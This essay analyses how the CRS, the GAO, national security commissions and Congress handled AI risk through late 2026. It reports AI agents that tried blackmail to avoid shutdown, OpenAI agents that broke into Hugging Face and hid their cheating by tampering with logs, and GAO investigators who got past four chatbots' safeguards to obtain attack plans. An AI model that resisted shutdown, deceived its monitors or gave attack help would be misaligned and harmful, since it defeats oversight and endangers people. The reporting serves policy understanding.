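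CRS analysts are more willing to judge claims they can check. Anthropic had said the government was "harming Anthropic irreparably." Harris and her colleagues compared the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with its annualized revenue of more than $47 billion. The contract is less than half a percent of that revenue, and they wrote that the government's actions "might not have a significant financial effect," though they noted that losing investors or other customers could do more damage. No such figures exist for the chance that people will lose control of a future system, so an analyst who wants to stay neutral has less evidence for judging that risk.

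CRS texts also become outdated quickly. In August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris quoted a Stanford report's finding that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal." In the April 2025 brief, she quoted a later edition's finding that language models had surpassed people on traditional English-language tests. CRS can revise a two-page brief fairly quickly. Between July 31 and October 14, 2026, it updated the Anthropic brief to include two court rulings, one for the company and one for the government. Long reports are harder to keep current. The June 2025 report came out before the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but it was still the main report on regulating AI in CRS's list in November 2026.

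Some revisions show how cautiously CRS treats danger. In July 2026 it wrote that AI "could be used" with biological tools to design drugs, and by November it had changed this to "is being used." It still attributed to "some researchers" the argument that AI "may" help produce harmful substances. The difference is defensible, because companies openly use AI to design drugs, while evidence about weapons is much harder to get. But a hurried reader could take the benefit as fact and the risk as opinion.

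Technical depth is a bigger problem. Laurie Harris wrote or co-wrote at least nine of the 20 products in the two general categories of CRS's list, and Todd Kuiken wrote or co-wrote four of the five about biology. Congressional staff know whom to call, but a few people have to cover a lot. In a footnote to the 2025 report, Harris described FLOP as a measure of "computational capacity and efficiency," but a training threshold counts total operations. In another, she wrote that GPT-4 was just under the 10²⁶ threshold, though it was at about a fifth of that according to the outside estimate Mowshowitz used. These errors are small in a policy overview, but they would matter to someone drafting a compute limit. Theohary and Sayler took their definition of an AI agent from IBM, which sells AI agents.

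The best argument for neutrality is that members of both parties can use the same text. A Republican who supports the president and a Democrat who supports Anthropic could both rely on the October brief for the dates, contracts and court rulings. If CRS had declared one side right, the other side would have had a reason to distrust its next brief on AI, which might be about a danger that both parties needed to understand.

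CRS could say more about catastrophe and remain neutral, though. An analyst could give several pages to loss of control, explain the best arguments for and against taking it seriously, and still recommend nothing. The analysts may have written little because few members asked about it, or they may have answered in confidential memoranda.

CRS has also made little use of the other studies written for the government. Harris cited the NSCAI's final report in August 2023, but for its influence on defense laws rather than its warnings. In 2025 she mentioned the commission only in a footnote about federal guidance. She cited a witness from the USCC's February 2024 hearing on Chinese AI policy but not the commission's proposal for an AGI program. Neither of the 2025 texts cites the Gladstone report, nor do the 2026 briefs on the executive order and Anthropic. CRS does write about studies that Congress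 orders, and it devoted a product to the biotechnology commission's final report, so it may have omitted Gladstone's report because Gladstone was a State Department contractor. But the 2025 report discusses licensing and compute thresholds, and Gladstone had written a detailed plan for both at public expense. Harris could have described that plan and its critics without endorsing either, as she did with Altman's proposal.

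## What has the Government Accountability Office found about AI risk?

In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agencies responsible for protecting power, water and other essential services had not measured how much danger AI posed to those services. None of their 17 risk assessments combined the likelihood of harm with its severity. GAO itself has not estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but in 2026 its investigators secretly tested four popular chatbots, and each gave them usable help in planning an attack.

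### Audits and technology assessments

In an audit, GAO compares what an agency did with a standard, such as a law, an executive order or federal guidance. If the agency falls short, GAO recommends a change, publishes the agency's reply, and publicly tracks whether the agency makes the change.

Agencies must respond to GAO's recommendations but can decline to follow them. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy tell certain agencies that an earlier order on regulating AI gave them duties, which some of them had not known. The office replied that nothing required it to tell them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. GAO kept the recommendation open and marked it as a priority, which is about all it can do without help from Congress.

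A technology assessment explains how a technology works and what it might do, then lists policy options for Congress, agencies, states, researchers or companies. One option is usually to do nothing new, and nobody has to respond to any of them. News reports often confuse these options with recommendations. FedScoop's *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI's human, environmental risks* presents a 2025 assessment as advice to act, although GAO listed the status quo among the options.

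GAO (2025) also offers two-page "spotlights" on new technologies, which take about three months. Its staff brief members and advise them on legislative proposals.

Members in the minority can request GAO's work too. Senator Maggie Hassan was the senior Democrat on a Republican-led committee when she asked for the chatbot tests. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can also start a study without a request, as happened with the December 2024 audit.

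### Seventeen assessments that did not measure the risk

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessments of 16 sectors and one subsector, elections. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) checked all 17 assessments against six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk.

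| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Where the others fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | Two were incomplete; one did not list its sources, for example |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Sixteen did part of this and one did none; only one assessment gave any likelihood |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 | None had a measure of both likelihood and harm |
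| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | One identified none |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 0 | Seven did so in part and ten not at all |

Together, the agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, and most could list sensible precautions, such as testing, backup systems and kill switches. But they couldn't say which dangers to address first, and often couldn't match precautions to specific dangers. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming any of them.

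The omission of likelihood matters because ranking risks by severity alone can put them in the wrong order. For example, a failure that would cost $1 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 million a year. A failure that would cost $50 million, one-twentieth as much, but has a 1-in-10 chance each year has an expected cost of $5 million a year.

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on its use in their sectors. Most had also followed a DHS template that did not ask for likelihood, a level of risk or remedies matched to risks. GAO seems to have found the template explanation persuasive, because its only recommendation was to DHS.

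The DHS guidance described three kinds of danger: attackers using AI, attackers manipulating the AI that runs infrastructure, and AI failing because of poor design or installation. The third is the closest to loss of control because it includes "unintended behavior," but it mostly covers ordinary malfunctions. An assessment built on these categories would provide little information about a system that escaped from its developer.

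### A recommendation still open two years later

DHS had improved its template by August 2024, while GAO was still conducting its review. In the new version, DHS asked agencies to match remedies to uses of AI and let them express risk in percentages or rankings. The template still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the updated template with all nine agencies.

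DHS agreed and expected to finish the guidance by March 31, 2025. The agencies' second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so the guidance would have come two months too late even if DHS had met that date. Days before the assessments were due, President Trump revoked the order that required them.

GAO still lists the recommendation as open. DHS explained that a March 2025 executive order had paused a 2024 memorandum on protecting infrastructure while the government reviewed its policy. In February 2026, DHS gave a new date of March 31, 2027, two years after the first. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general, but it is unclear whether any must now write a separate assessment for AI.

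The published audit gives Congress limited help in pressing the agencies. GAO did not name the agencies that had done badly, because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so a member who oversees dams or hospitals can't tell whether those sectors were among the worst.

### Why GAO does not forecast catastrophe

GAO faulted the agencies for leaving out likelihood. Only weeks earlier, Willis and colleagues at RAND had refused to give a probability for an AI catastrophe. The two positions are compatible because nobody has the kind of evidence about the end of civilization that agencies have about attacks on water plants. People have attacked water plants before and engineers can inspect the plants' software, so an agency can say something about the chance that attackers will trick that software.

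The difficulty remains for water plants, however. Officials at DHS's cybersecurity agency told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors and might not be much for some time. GAO mainly checked whether an assessment included each element, not whether the agency had got it right. By that test, an agency that made up a percentage could do better than one that admitted it did not know. Where data are scarce, a ranking with reasons, which the newer DHS template permits, is probably the better answer.

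GAO's own rules also discourage forecasts. Government auditing standards require enough appropriate evidence to give a "reasonable basis" for each finding. The evidence for a disaster that has never happened would be theory and expert opinion, which an auditor can report but not verify. An audit also needs a benchmark to judge against, and no law states how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

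An auditor can establish whether an agency has measured a risk, whether its instructions required it to, and whether it later did what it promised. These findings are modest but hard to dispute. People who think the danger is exaggerated and people who think it is extreme can both accept that 16 of the 17 assessments gave no likelihood, though the audit doesn't establish whether the unmeasured risk is large.

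### What developers have not disclosed

GAO has said more about the technology itself in a series of assessments of generative AI. In the first, it found that the models' benefits and risks were "still unclear for many applications." It based the next, finished in October 2024, largely on interviews with eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and on documents they had published. Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* reports GAO's conclusion that developers are not always open with the public about their models' weaknesses.

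GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (April 2025) named five risks to people: unsafe systems, poor data privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintended bias and a lack of accountability. GAO wrote that it was hard to say anything definite about these risks because the technology was changing fast and private developers did not disclose some key technical information. Environmental effects were also hard to assess because companies generally did not report how much energy and water their models used, so GAO could not say what share of data centers' electricity goes to generative AI.

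GAO described AI systems as "black boxes" that even their designers do not fully understand, according to MeriTalk. Developers and users therefore have limited ability to foresee safety problems and "can only mitigate problems as they arise." GAO also warned that the available tests may not accurately predict what a system can do. Gladstone had made a similar argument about testing and concluded that some models were too dangerous to train. Mitigating problems as they arise is tolerable when a system gives a wrong answer, but much less so when the damage is irreversible.

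GAO also used the term "loss of control," but for a much milder risk than Gladstone meant. In the passage FedScoop quotes, GAO describes the risk that a system "may devolve to threatening users with blackmail, claiming to spy on individuals" and other harmful behavior. That describes a chatbot that says alarming things, and the company running it can switch it off. A legislator who saw the term in both documents could easily think GAO had endorsed Gladstone's warning, though GAO had hardly considered that warning.

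GAO's policy options were mild. For the risks to people, it suggested that the government encourage developers to use voluntary frameworks, that industry share good practices and set standards, or that everyone carry on as before. It acknowledged that internal tests and outside reviews based on the frameworks might not be enough. It listed better data collection only for environmental effects, where it suggested encouraging companies to report but noted that they might consider the information proprietary. The assessment's biggest gap is that it left out mandatory disclosure, because missing information was GAO's main obstacle and it could have listed the option without endorsing it.

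### AI agents

In September 2025, GAO examined AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own as well as producing text or images. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warned that an agent might misunderstand its user's goal or act unethically to achieve it, and mentioned a test in which AI agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The test is closer to Gladstone's concern because the agents resisted an attempt to stop them. But GAO described it in only one sentence and did not say who ran it or how artificial the situation was.

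GAO's most useful point was that many existing testing methods do not suit agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with other systems. It asked policymakers how to evaluate agents before use and monitor them afterward. That question proved relevant ten months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Other parts of the spotlight quickly became outdated. GAO described agents as limited to specific uses and cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30% of software tasks by itself. The spotlight is a two-page introduction that GAO labels "not an audit product," so its figures are not official measurements.

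### Testing four chatbots in secret

For its very different 2026 study, GAO tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its investigators posed as ordinary customers that spring, and GAO published the results on November 18. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO chose the platforms from survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid.

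Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, the investigators judged the resulting plans largely viable, though some details were wrong. GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not say which platform produced which results.

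This is good evidence that a determined user could defeat the safeguards, because one success proves that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't reliably show how often that happens. A method that worked only 47% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in four tests out of four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few tests for statistical significance or for comparisons between platforms.

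Anthropic's more important objection, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), was that GAO had no baseline and so could not measure uplift. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO conceded the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, but said AI had cut work that could have taken weeks or months to hours. That may well be true, but GAO could have checked it by giving the same scenarios to investigators without AI. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI asked which details came from which source.

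The DHS report on chemical and biological weapons had predicted that AI would lower the barriers for attackers. GAO's tests fit that prediction for more conventional attacks, but they do not measure how far the barriers fell.

All four companies replied that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI said a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests that had led to three bad responses. That is encouraging, but rerunning old prompts doesn't show how the new model would respond to someone who changes their approach after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did.

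GAO made no recommendations, because it was studying companies. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, called what to do next "almost a society or a civilization question."

### Private companies and long delays

GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records but no general right to inspect a private company. Its investigators can pose as customers without anyone's permission, but that only shows them how a product behaves. An investigator with a paid account can't find out whether a company's security would stop a foreign spy or what an unreleased model can do, and some of Gladstone's most serious claims were about these two questions.

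Most of GAO's AI work therefore concerns the government's own use of the technology. In 2026 it audited gaps in federal guidance on AI and privacy, and it examined what agencies had learned from buying AI in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. In 2025 it counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten bodies that oversee or advise on AI, according to FedScoop's *AI requirements are racking up across government, GAO says*. GAO does not appear to have audited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The center would be a natural subject because it is a public body, and GAO could examine whether it has the staff, access and methods to find dangerous abilities.

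In April 2025 Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, told senators that the office had issued more than 50 reports on AI in recent years and tripled the number of staff working on the subject, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Chief Dishes on Fed AI Data, Tracks DOGE Data Footprint*. He expected much of its future AI work to be about the quality of agencies' data, which he called "not good."

GAO's thorough work takes time. The infrastructure audit took ten months. The assessment of generative AI appeared nearly two years after Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters had asked for it, according to Senator Markey's office. A May 2026 report, covered in MeriTalk's *GAO Develops AI Competitiveness Framework Amid Global Battle for Dominance*, took more than two years. It explains how an analyst could compare countries' AI competitiveness but does not compare them. By then, the USCC had already told Congress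 to race China to AGI. GAO's care usefully counters that kind of confidence, but a method is little help to a member of Congress who must vote before anyone applies it.

### GAO's findings in Congress

Members of Congress have used GAO's AI work most directly to question agencies about their own systems. In September 2025, GAO director Carol Harris told a House subcommittee that officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs saw federal AI policy as a possible obstacle to adopting generative AI. According to FedScoop, Representative Morgan Luttrell used the same hearing to challenge the department's claim that its facilities were using AI nationwide, saying that some lacked the infrastructure. The members were asking whether the department could make AI work, much as the NSCAI had asked about the Pentagon.

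GAO sent the infrastructure audit to more than a dozen members of Congress, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who led the House task force on AI. It came out in the same month as the task force's report, too late to shape it. No bill appears to have come directly from the audit. More recently, Nick Marinos, who manages GAO's cybersecurity work, suggested that Congress revisit the main law on federal information security in 2027 because of AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

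The chatbot tests got a much faster response. On the day GAO published them, Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, said one of its first hearings would be about AI risks. She also plans to look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. She had already co-sponsored a bill for a federal AI safety office in 2024, but the tests gave her a demonstration by Congress's own investigators, which colleagues will find harder to dismiss than an anonymous quotation from a company employee.

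## Do these studies change what legislators do?

These studies sometimes change what legislators do, most often when a crisis has already made legislators want to act. The political scientist Jordan Tama found that national security commissions lead to reform more often than their reputation suggests, though he couldn't fully separate a commission's influence from that of the crisis around it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress wrote letters, held a hearing and introduced bills. They seem to have relied much more on AI researchers, company disclosures and their own earlier drafts than on government-commissioned studies.

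### Fifty-one commissions

Tama's *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011) analyzes all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book with Tama's reply, describes his method. He counted only temporary advisory panels that included at least one private citizen and had to finish within four years. He checked whether the government adopted each panel's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

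The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

Commissions formed in response to a crisis did best. A narrow mandate also helped. So did being set up by the executive branch, which appoints members faster than Congress does and tends to choose people who disagree less with one another. Tama concluded that political credibility mattered more than expertise.

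By these criteria the NSCAI had poor prospects, since Congress created it, no crisis prompted it, and its mandate was very broad. It still got 19 recommendations into one law, by its own count. The 9/11 Commission also came from Congress with a broad mandate, so those two disadvantages don't rule out success. Both commissions campaigned hard for their proposals. Harold Brown, who led a commission on the intelligence agencies in the 1990s, told Tama that his commission "didn't make a big push."

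Tama's definition leaves out the Gladstone report, GAO's audits and CRS's briefs because no temporary panel wrote them. His results are at most a hint about how those documents affect legislators.

### What counts as success?

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reviewed twelve commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to the attacks of September 2001. She found that most had recommended similar reforms and that the government had done little about them. Holsti and colleagues show that this finding is compatible with Tama's much more optimistic one. Zegart asked whether agencies had carried out the advice, whereas Tama asked only whether the government had adopted it. Most of the commissions Zegart reviewed also worked in years without a major crisis.

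Tama's test is a fair way to judge commissioners, since their work has usually ended by the time anyone carries out a reform, but it is lenient when applied to the reforms themselves. For example, Congress adopted the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a director of national intelligence but gave the director much less power over budgets and staff than the commission wanted.

The impact scores are weaker evidence than the adoption record. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, objected that Brown's commission scored 2.78 while a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of the terrorism commission's main recommendations over the next year and a half. Johnson had worked for Brown's commission, so he had a stake in its reputation, but his doubt about the scores is justified. The median commission's score came from six interviews, and some scores came from only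 two. If one of six raters changes an answer by two points, the average moves by 0.33, which is more than the 0.30 gap between the two commissions. Some raters had also served on the commissions they were rating.

### Six ways a study could work

**Ready-made bill text** saves legislators work. If they used a study's draft, the law should contain wording that matches that draft and nothing earlier. The NSCAI is a good example, because it wrote drafts and its sponsors said they used them. Anyone can supply a draft, however, and whoever writes the first one gets to propose its thresholds. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated its own AI safety bill to a few congressional offices, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' (2026) *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and immediate danger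 of a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or did $1 billion in damage. The disaster would also have to stem from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. Safety advocates called this weaker than a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

**Members who sponsor or join a study** can carry its ideas into law themselves. Evidence of this would include the same people working on both the study and the bill, and proposals that appear in both. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the House task force on AI in 2024, each co-wrote a major AI safety bill in 2026. But their task force's report had no separate chapter on catastrophic risk, so the task force may have contributed experienced sponsors more than content. Tama thinks a commission always needs a champion in government, though the champion may appear only after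 the commission has reported.

Putting current legislators on a commission can make agreement harder. Twelve of the 18 members of President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt were serving in Congress, and only 11 members supported the final proposals. Tama's (2011) *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* attributes this to the constant partisan pressure on serving members and suggests appointing respected former members instead.

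**Unanimous bipartisan authorship** gives political cover to politicians in both parties. More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied were unanimous. For example, the idea of a director of national intelligence dates back to at least 1971, but it gained momentum only when the unanimous 9/11 Commission recommended it in 2004. Congress's own earlier inquiry into the attacks included no private citizens, drew harsh dissents from some of its members, and attracted little public support for its proposals. The comparison is useful because both inquiries followed the same crisis, although the commission also ran a much longer publicity campaign. Unanimity is not always enough, since all twelve USCC commissioners backed a race to AGI that Congress did not fund.

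If timing with the defense bill matters, recommendations that arrive before the committees start drafting should do better than similar ones that arrive later. The NSCAI's early successes fit this pattern, but its early recommendations were also generally more modest than those in its final report, which may explain their success. Legislators can also run out of time to act. In September 2026, the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

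A crisis can lead legislators to act on a study that was largely ignored when it came out. In January 2001, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The press barely reported it, and the new president and vice president declined a briefing. In the days after September 11, journalists rediscovered the report and Senator Joseph Lieberman called both men to testify. He then introduced a bill based on their main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist." The aide can't know that, but the sequence of events strongly suggests that the report had some effect.

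A study has **the authority of a government label** if legislators take its claims more seriously because the government paid for it. The State Department's name got the Gladstone report into the news, but there is little sign that it made Congress take the report more seriously. Tama's account suggests why. A commission gets its authority from its independence, its members' stature and, above all, its mix of parties, and an agency can't get these by paying a contractor for a report. GAO's name had much more effect in November 2026, when its chatbot tests led Senator Hassan to promise a hearing the same day. Members already knew GAO, and Hassan had asked for the tests herself.

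### Cause, support or delay?

When a law follows a study, the study may have persuaded people. Legislators may also have already wanted the law and ordered the study to build support for it, or a crisis may have led to both. A study ordered to build support for a change can still persuade people. One reviewer of Tama's book notes that Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger sponsored a 1983 commission on the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut to advance changes he already favored. Former officials told Tama that the commission's report strengthened Weinberger's case against the American presence in Lebanon and hastened the withdrawal.

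The main weakness in Tama's statistics is that he compared commissions with one another, rather than comparing crises with and without a commission. If crises led to reform by themselves, commissions formed after crises would still look more successful than others. Congress passed three major counterterrorism laws in the three years after September 11, the first of which, the Patriot Act, passed within weeks and without any commission.

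Tama's best reply is the intelligence reorganization of 2004. It had not happened in nearly three years of crisis, and President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees initially opposed it. They gave way after the 9/11 Commission published its proposals and the public supported them. Tama's article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* calls this role a "focal point" because many people want change after a crisis, and a commission gives them one plan to agree on.

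The most convincing evidence that a study persuaded legislators is a change that powerful people opposed before the study and accepted after it. If Congress adopts only what the sponsors had already proposed, the study probably gave them support rather than changing their minds. Dated drafts are very useful because they show what a sponsor wanted before reading the study.

Signs that a study was ordered to delay action include a deadline after an election and a mandate that avoids the awkward question. President Bush's 2004 commission on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had both. Tama writes in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that Bush created it mainly to defuse political pressure, and Democrats complained that it could not examine how his White House had used the intelligence. It reported in 2005, after he had won reelection. Yet Tama also credits it with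 helping to bring about major intelligence reforms, so a study ordered to avoid action may still lead to it.

That is partly because nobody controls a commission once it exists. Rhett Dawson, who ran the staff of two commissions, compared the experience to "watching a hog learning to ice-skate." President Johnson's commission on the 1967 riots embarrassed him by implying that his social programs were failing. Its report sold more than two million copies but led to no significant policy change, so publicity is not a reliable measure of a study's influence.

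### What members did after the Hugging Face attack

In 2024, Greg Allen said that only an outside shock was likely to make the United States ban large training runs. That claim can now be tested, at least in part. If the NSCAI or Gladstone report had been revived as the Hart-Rudman study was, legislators would have invited the team that wrote it to testify, or introduced its proposals as bills.

Work on some of the 2026 bills began before the attack on Hugging Face. Lau, Frame and Lennett's (2026) *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft in June. It would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill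 to test models before deployment. Lieu and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' (2026) *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was behind it, so the sponsors of the July bills had very little time to write anything in response. The attack probably drew attention to these bills but did little to shape them at first.

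The attack's influence on later proposals is clearer. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On September 9, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would develop ways to find and control AI agents.

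Senators sought evidence about the Hugging Face breach directly from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and demanded documents by October 1, and that Richard Blumenthal sent his own letter. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about OpenAI's models.

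Hawley then held a hearing on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes five witnesses: the heads of the AI testing organizations METR and Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress; a Georgetown law professor; and an executive from a firm that protects industrial control systems. Sam Altman declined to come. None of the five witnesses represented an earlier government study.

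Chris Painter of METR told senators in detail what had happened. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that those that found ways to cheat on the test spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. A study from 2021 or 2024 could not offer senators such a detailed account of a real incident. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

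Press accounts of the letters, the bills and the hearing mention none of the government-commissioned studies. This is only moderately strong evidence that members ignored them, because reporters rarely list what is in a witness's written statement or a staff memorandum. Members can also use a study's ideas without knowing where they came from. Senator Joni Ernst said at the hearing that if the United States paused, China would not. The NSCAI and the USCC had both based their advice on that rivalry, but the argument was so common in Washington that she could have heard it elsewhere. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, challenged her claim, asking why China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run wild.

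### The researcher who resigned

Jacob Coxon's public warning when he resigned from Anthropic in early September may have moved Congress more than any of the studies did. He said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the policy adviser Sam Silverman calls the warning the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That can't be true of those who had attended hearings and briefings since 2023, but many others may have paid no attention until then.

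Gladstone had collected similar warnings from company insiders two years earlier. Those insiders had good reasons to stay anonymous, whereas Coxon gave his name and gave up his job. He also spoke after the Hugging Face attack, so it is impossible to say how much of the reaction was due to him.

The boldest bill came two weeks later, on September 23, when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Gladstone's plan also included a new agency, government approval and prison sentences, but nothing suggests that Sanders used the Gladstone report. He credited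 the bill to the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country," Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports, and employees of AI companies endorsed it.

Allen had said only that a shock was necessary for a ban, and so far the shock has not led to one. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' (2026) *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By the start of December, Congress had enacted neither a ban nor milder rules for frontier models. Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Witnesses had discussed the danger of such systems at Hawley's hearing, and companies had been discussing it for months.

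The old studies were also poorly suited to the moment. The NSCAI report had barely covered the risk of AI escaping its developers' control or the regulation of developers. The Gladstone report had covered both, but it had no commissioners from both parties to vouch for its plan, and the industry had long since exceeded the limits on training that it offered as examples. Lieberman, by contrast, had taken up one specific proposal from a bipartisan commission led by two former senators.

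### A new study, or a faster one?

Members did not rush to order new studies either. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies (Lau and colleagues). The White House announced the most prominent new study. Jay Clayton, who leads President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force," promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

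Baird wants Congress to create a commission that would deliver its first report in six months. Tama's findings favor parts of her proposal, since there is a crisis, the commission would be bipartisan and the deadline is short. Other parts look less promising. The members would include leaders of congressional committees, who would face the same pressures as the legislators on the debt commission. They would also include AI developers, which would raise the NSCAI's conflict-of-interest problem again. The mandate would be broad, covering the government's role, companies' duties, information sharing and agreements with other countries, including China.

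Baird also notes that preparation can begin without Congress. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a private task force on sharing intelligence. By her account, it produced a blueprint in six months, agencies began to follow it, and the 9/11 Commission later incorporated its recommendations. She is praising her own foundation's work, but a private group can start sooner than a commission whose members Congress has yet to appoint. If the new Congress created her commission in January 2027 and immediately filled every seat, the first report would be due in July, a year after the attack.
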